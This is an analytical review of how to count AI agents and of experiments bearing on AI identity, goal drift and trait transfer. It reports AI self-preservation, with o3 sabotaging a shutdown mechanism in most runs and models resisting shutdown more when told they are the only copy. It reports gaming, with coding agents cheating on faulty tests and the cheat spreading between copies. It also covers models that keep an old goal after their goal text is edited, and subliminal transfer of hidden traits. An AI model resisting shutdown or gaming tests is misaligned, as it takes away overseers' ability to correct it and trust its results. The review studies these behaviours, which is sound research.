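Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, list what shapes a language model's goals: the training text, the examples and rewards of later training, the developer's instructions, the user's request and whatever the model encounters during a task. Some of this ends up in the network weights, and the rest is in the context, the text the model is processing. Someone can copy either one without the other. Experiments on language models test whether copies with the same weights or the same instructions go on behaving alike. They can't confirm or refute theorems about agents that choose their next utility function, because a language model has no stored utility function.

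### What could count as the agent

Two conversations with the same model are two instances, or running sessions, that share weights but not context. Whether they are one agent or two depends on what the agent is.

| If the agent is | Opening a second session | Ending a session | Retiring the model but storing its weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | Puts the same agent to work in two places | Leaves the agent intact | Stops the agent until somebody restarts it |
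| The instance | Creates another agent | Deletes an agent, unless somebody keeps the conversation | Ends every running agent |
| The trained character, a pattern of values and habits found across sessions | Adds nothing new if the character is the same | Leaves the agent intact | Leaves the agent intact if the next model has the same character |
| The line of versions | Adds nothing new | Leaves the agent intact | Changes the agent, much as a rewrite would |

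If the agent is the instance, an exact copy needs the same context as well as the same weights. Two new sessions with identical instructions are copies of each other, and so are two continuations of one conversation, but a new session is not a copy of one that has been running for a week. Arbel and colleagues point out that a developer can copy the weights alone, the weights with their instructions, or the whole conversation so far. If two copies inherit different parts of the original, it may be unclear which one continues the original.

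Arbel and colleagues ask whom the law should penalise when an AI does harm, so they count agents by their goals. They imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty. Betty breaks the rules, but Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter her. But suppose each twin is happy as long as either of them gets what she wants. Then punishing only one twin fails because the other can still satisfy them both, so the law should treat them as a single agent. By this test, the egoist's two copies count as two agents, while two paperclip maximisers count as one.

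The same test determines whether ending one conversation with Claude Opus 4.5 shuts an agent down. If all the instances have the same goals, the others will keep pursuing them. If each user's request gives an instance its own goal, perhaps nobody else will pursue it. Training a model to be helpful could make it want the user to get help, or make it want to be the one who helps. Only the second goal contains a "me", which in a copy would refer to the copy instead of the original.

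The test is hard to apply in practice because whether two instances behave alike doesn't reliably show whether they share a goal. A model may also start many copies of itself for one job, or join a team of models from other companies. Over time, new weights, instructions and memories may replace everything an agent began with.

Arbel and colleagues propose to avoid these questions with "algorithmic corporations", companies that people own and AIs run. Each company would hold its own money and computing power, so the AIs in charge would have a reason to share control only with AIs that have the same goals. Companies that chose badly would tend to run out of resources, and the law could treat each surviving company as one agent. The AIs in charge would still need a way to judge one another's goals, so the proposal depends largely on whether companies that judge badly fail before they do serious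 harm.

### The identity that a prompt supplies

*The Artificial Self* (2026) tested which of these identities models prefer. A follow-up by another author, *incoherent ai identities can also be stable*, describes the method. The experimenter puts a description of the model's identity in its system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation. The model then reads several other descriptions and rates how much it would like to switch to each, on a five-point scale. In one of the original experiments, a self-contradictory description that identified the model with its weights scored far below the rest. According to *The Artificial Self*, this is because predicting text involves modelling its writer, and a coherent writer is easier to model.

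The follow-up used descriptions of six identities, including the weights, the single conversation, the character and the line of versions, and added a contradictory version of each. One contradictory version described the model as feeling solidarity with other instances and also called them strangers. Across 29,400 ratings from five models, every consistent description scored higher on average than its contradictory version. But when a contradictory description was already in the model's prompt, it received the highest average rating in 36 of 48 set-ups and the second highest in the other 12.

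GPT-4o and Grok 4.3 account for most of this result, since in every set-up both preferred their assigned identity. Claude Opus 4.6 usually noticed the contradictions. Sometimes it rejected the description, but at other times it concluded that they reflected real uncertainty, or that somebody had planted them and it could ignore them.

Such ratings give little evidence about whether the weights contain a lasting identity. A model that acted on them would keep its present identity, which looks like reflective stability, but the experimenter had only just supplied that identity. With a different prompt, the same weights would have produced ratings that favored a different one. The ratings also had no consequences, because nobody carried out a switch. Some may simply reflect how well an option matched the prompt, which is the reason Grok 4.3 gave for a top score.

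### Shutdown and stored weights

A model's response to shutdown might be better evidence of what it treats as itself. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when the instruction to allow shutdown used "the machine" instead of "yourself", though other models didn't show this difference. Models that already resisted did so more often when the prompt included a statement that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues think this suggests that some models extend their concern for themselves to their copies.

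There is a simpler explanation. Even the chess robot, which cares only about wins, has more reason to resist when it is the only copy. The prompt also changed two things at once, by telling the model both that it had no other copy and that the shutdown was permanent. A better test would vary what happens after the shutdown:

| After the shutdown | Agent that wants its task done | Agent that wants its weights to survive | Agent that wants this session to continue |
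|---|---|---|---|
| A copy finishes the task | No reason to resist | No reason to resist | Reason to resist |
| The developer stores the weights, but nobody finishes the task | Reason to resist | No reason to resist | Reason to resist |
| A different model finishes the task, and the developer deletes the weights | No reason to resist | Reason to resist | Reason to resist |

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its models, partly because of what it called "safety risks related to shutdown-avoidant behaviors by models". This promise corresponds to the second row. Arbel and colleagues object that such a promise can make a model accept shutdown only if the thing preserved shares the model's goals.

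Even a developer's promise to save a model's weights may not be enough to satisfy the model. Weights that nobody runs can't pursue a goal such as winning chess games, so an agent with an unselfish goal would gain more from a promise that somebody else will finish its work. An agent that cares about its session would also want the developer to save the conversation and resume it later. A promise to save the weights best suits a model that cares about its weights, and the shutdown tests don't establish that models do.

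### The same goal after different histories

An agent built on a language model often has its goal written in its system prompt. That text is the closest thing it has to a stored goal, and anyone can copy it exactly. But each instance's context grows as it works, so copies that start with the same goal soon have different histories.

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models keep a written goal under pressure. The models managed a simulated investment fund and were told either to maximise profits or to minimise emissions, which required different stocks. They then received news reports and messages from staff and investors that favoured the other goal, but no instruction to change. Drift was the share of its budget that a model invested according to its goal in a run without pressure, minus the share it invested that way under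 pressure. If these shares were 80% and 60%, for example, the drift was 0.2.

When the prompt only stated the goal of making profits, the four models tested, all now old, had drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93. A more forceful prompt, which told them to ignore every other aim, reduced the drift considerably. With such a prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that models process.

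In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models and found almost no drift over 30 steps, except in GPT-4o-mini. They then had the newer models take over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further from the goal in the next ten steps. Models that reason before they answer did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal.

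These successors inherited another agent's memory but not its program. AIXI would treat such a history only as evidence about its environment. A language model also tends to continue the patterns in its context, so it can repeat its predecessor's mistakes. Arike and colleagues had found that this tendency grew as the context became longer.

Menon and colleagues also edited each model's goal and had it continue from its own history. Each model first pursued profits for 15 steps. They then rewrote the original system prompt to ask for lower emissions, without announcing the change, and ran the model for ten more steps. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it could reason first. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profits.

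In those two models, the inherited history had more influence than the written goal. The models may have acted this way without judging the old goal to be better, even though their behaviour looks like goal protection. Menon and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models had missed the change or had decided to carry on as before. The experiment shows that replacing the goal text in a copy may not change what the copy does.

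Some of the measured drift comes from the stocks a successor inherits rather than the purchases it makes. Menon and colleagues score drift by the state of the portfolio at each step. If everything is invested, the score is the share held in the wrong stocks. Suppose a successor inherits 100 in the wrong stocks, sells nothing, and invests 25 of new money in the right ones. Its score is 100/125 = 0.8, although every purchase served the right goal. Many models did something like this after inheriting a portfolio. Menon and colleagues still count it as drift because the models were instructed to use the whole budget, including stocks they already held.

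Drift can level off as a conversation gets longer. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that it did, and that reminders of the goal lowered the level. Suppose, for illustration, that each turn adds 0.02 to the drift and removes a fifth of what was there before. The drift then settles at 0.02/0.2 = 0.1. If reminders halve the amount added, it settles at 0.05. Without reminders, two copies pushed in opposite directions would settle about 0.2 apart.

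### Copies that see one another's work

Copies can also influence one another while they work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on cheating in programming tasks. In the first 14, all the agents were copies of OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna with separate contexts. Each problem had one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The agents had instructions not to write code just to pass a test and to report any task they couldn't complete as specified.

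Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, where code that passed the tests was marked "accepted". Among agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. All the agents had the same weights and the same written rule, but the contents of one file changed how almost all of them behaved. Someone who had only seen the agents work alone would not have predicted this.

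In one experiment, another copy of the model reviewed the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Cheating still spread. Of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record, 59 cheated themselves, although nearly all the cheats were marked "rejected". Copies with the same weights could recognise a cheat when reviewing code and still cheat when writing it.

Vaid considers two explanations for why agents copy the cheat. Its acceptance may act as permission, or the cheat may show other agents a method that works. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line was added saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, which suggests that permission matters. But 68% is still a large majority, so seeing a method that works seems to matter too. Neither explanation requires the agents to have acquired a new long-term goal.

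The habit also depended heavily on context. Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70% of those who had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those who had not. When a new instance took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. The weights were the same throughout, and most of the change disappeared with the conversation. Starting a new instance is a fairly effective remedy here, but it also discards anything useful the old one had learned and not written down.

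Vaid then built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. One agent in each network had to cheat in every round. On the first problem, the share of the other agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, that share reached only 12%. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depended strongly on the task. This kind of spread differs from natural selection because the habit passed between existing agents, without any of them having to leave more copies.

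Not all models imitate the cheats they see. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's tests, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw a cheat that had been accepted. Sharing weights makes copies likely to respond to the same situation in the same way, but whether they imitate a cheat or report it depends on the model.

### Traits that pass through training

Developers often train one model on the output of another. The student model doesn't get the teacher's weights or context, but it can still pick up traits that the training text never mentions. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect and called it subliminal learning. In their main experiment, a teacher model with a strong preference for a particular animal generated sequences of numbers. The researchers removed any output that wasn't numbers and trained a student on the rest. The student developed a preference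 for the same animal.

Cloud and colleagues gave a theoretical explanation for students that start with the same weights as their teacher. The idea is easiest to see for a small change. Let d be the change that gave the teacher its trait, and let J be the matrix that describes how small changes in the weights affect the model's outputs. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJd. The overlap between this direction and the teacher's original change is

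d · JᵀJd = |Jd|² ≥ 0

So the step never moves the student away from the teacher's change, whatever the text is about. This doesn't guarantee that a particular trait will appear. The result also depends on both models starting from the same weights, since otherwise their outputs would differ for many other reasons.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) examined how much a teacher and student model need to have in common for the student to pick up the teacher's preference. They measured how much more likely each student was to name the teacher's favourite animal than control students trained on numbers from a model without the preference.

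| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

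The effect was by far the strongest between copies of the same model, but it also occurred between much less similar models. When students learned directly from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, copies had no consistent advantage. Most of these experiments used very small models. Some of the strongest transfer between different models came after long training that made the student worse at predicting ordinary text.

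Other results suggest that the effect is fragile. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of preferences for three animals between an OLMo model and a Qwen model, in either direction. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of a small added set. Tang and colleagues did find transfer when training all the weights, though in a much smaller model.

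Nief and colleagues also showed that how strongly the student shows the trait can depend on the prompt. They trained a Qwen model on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using Qwen's usual system prompt. In one version, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with that prompt, but in only 12.9% without it. The rate before training was 8.9%. A developer who tested the student without the usual prompt could easily have missed most of the change.

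Filtering the text more carefully may not help. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones, keeping only how often each number occurred. In the Pythia models, 40% to 92% of the effect remained, but in the OLMo models only 5% to 36% did. A trait can also pass without any text from the teacher. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), the teacher was a judge that scored the student's answers, and the student picked up the judge's trait from the scores alone. The transfer stopped when the researchers removed the difference in reward between judges.

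In these experiments, a preference passed from a teacher to its successor without the teacher having to choose or foresee it, whereas an agent in the model of Everitt and colleagues chooses its successor's utility function. A favourite animal is very different from a lasting goal, however, and none of the experiments tested whether a language model would try to pass on its goals.

If a model did try, this would be an unreliable way to do it. Tang and colleagues found that some versions of a model were good at passing on a preference but poor at acquiring one, and others were the reverse. Stronger preferences also didn't always pass on better. When they taught teacher models to love bears with first-person instead of third-person statements, the teachers' preference was stronger, but their students acquired less of it.
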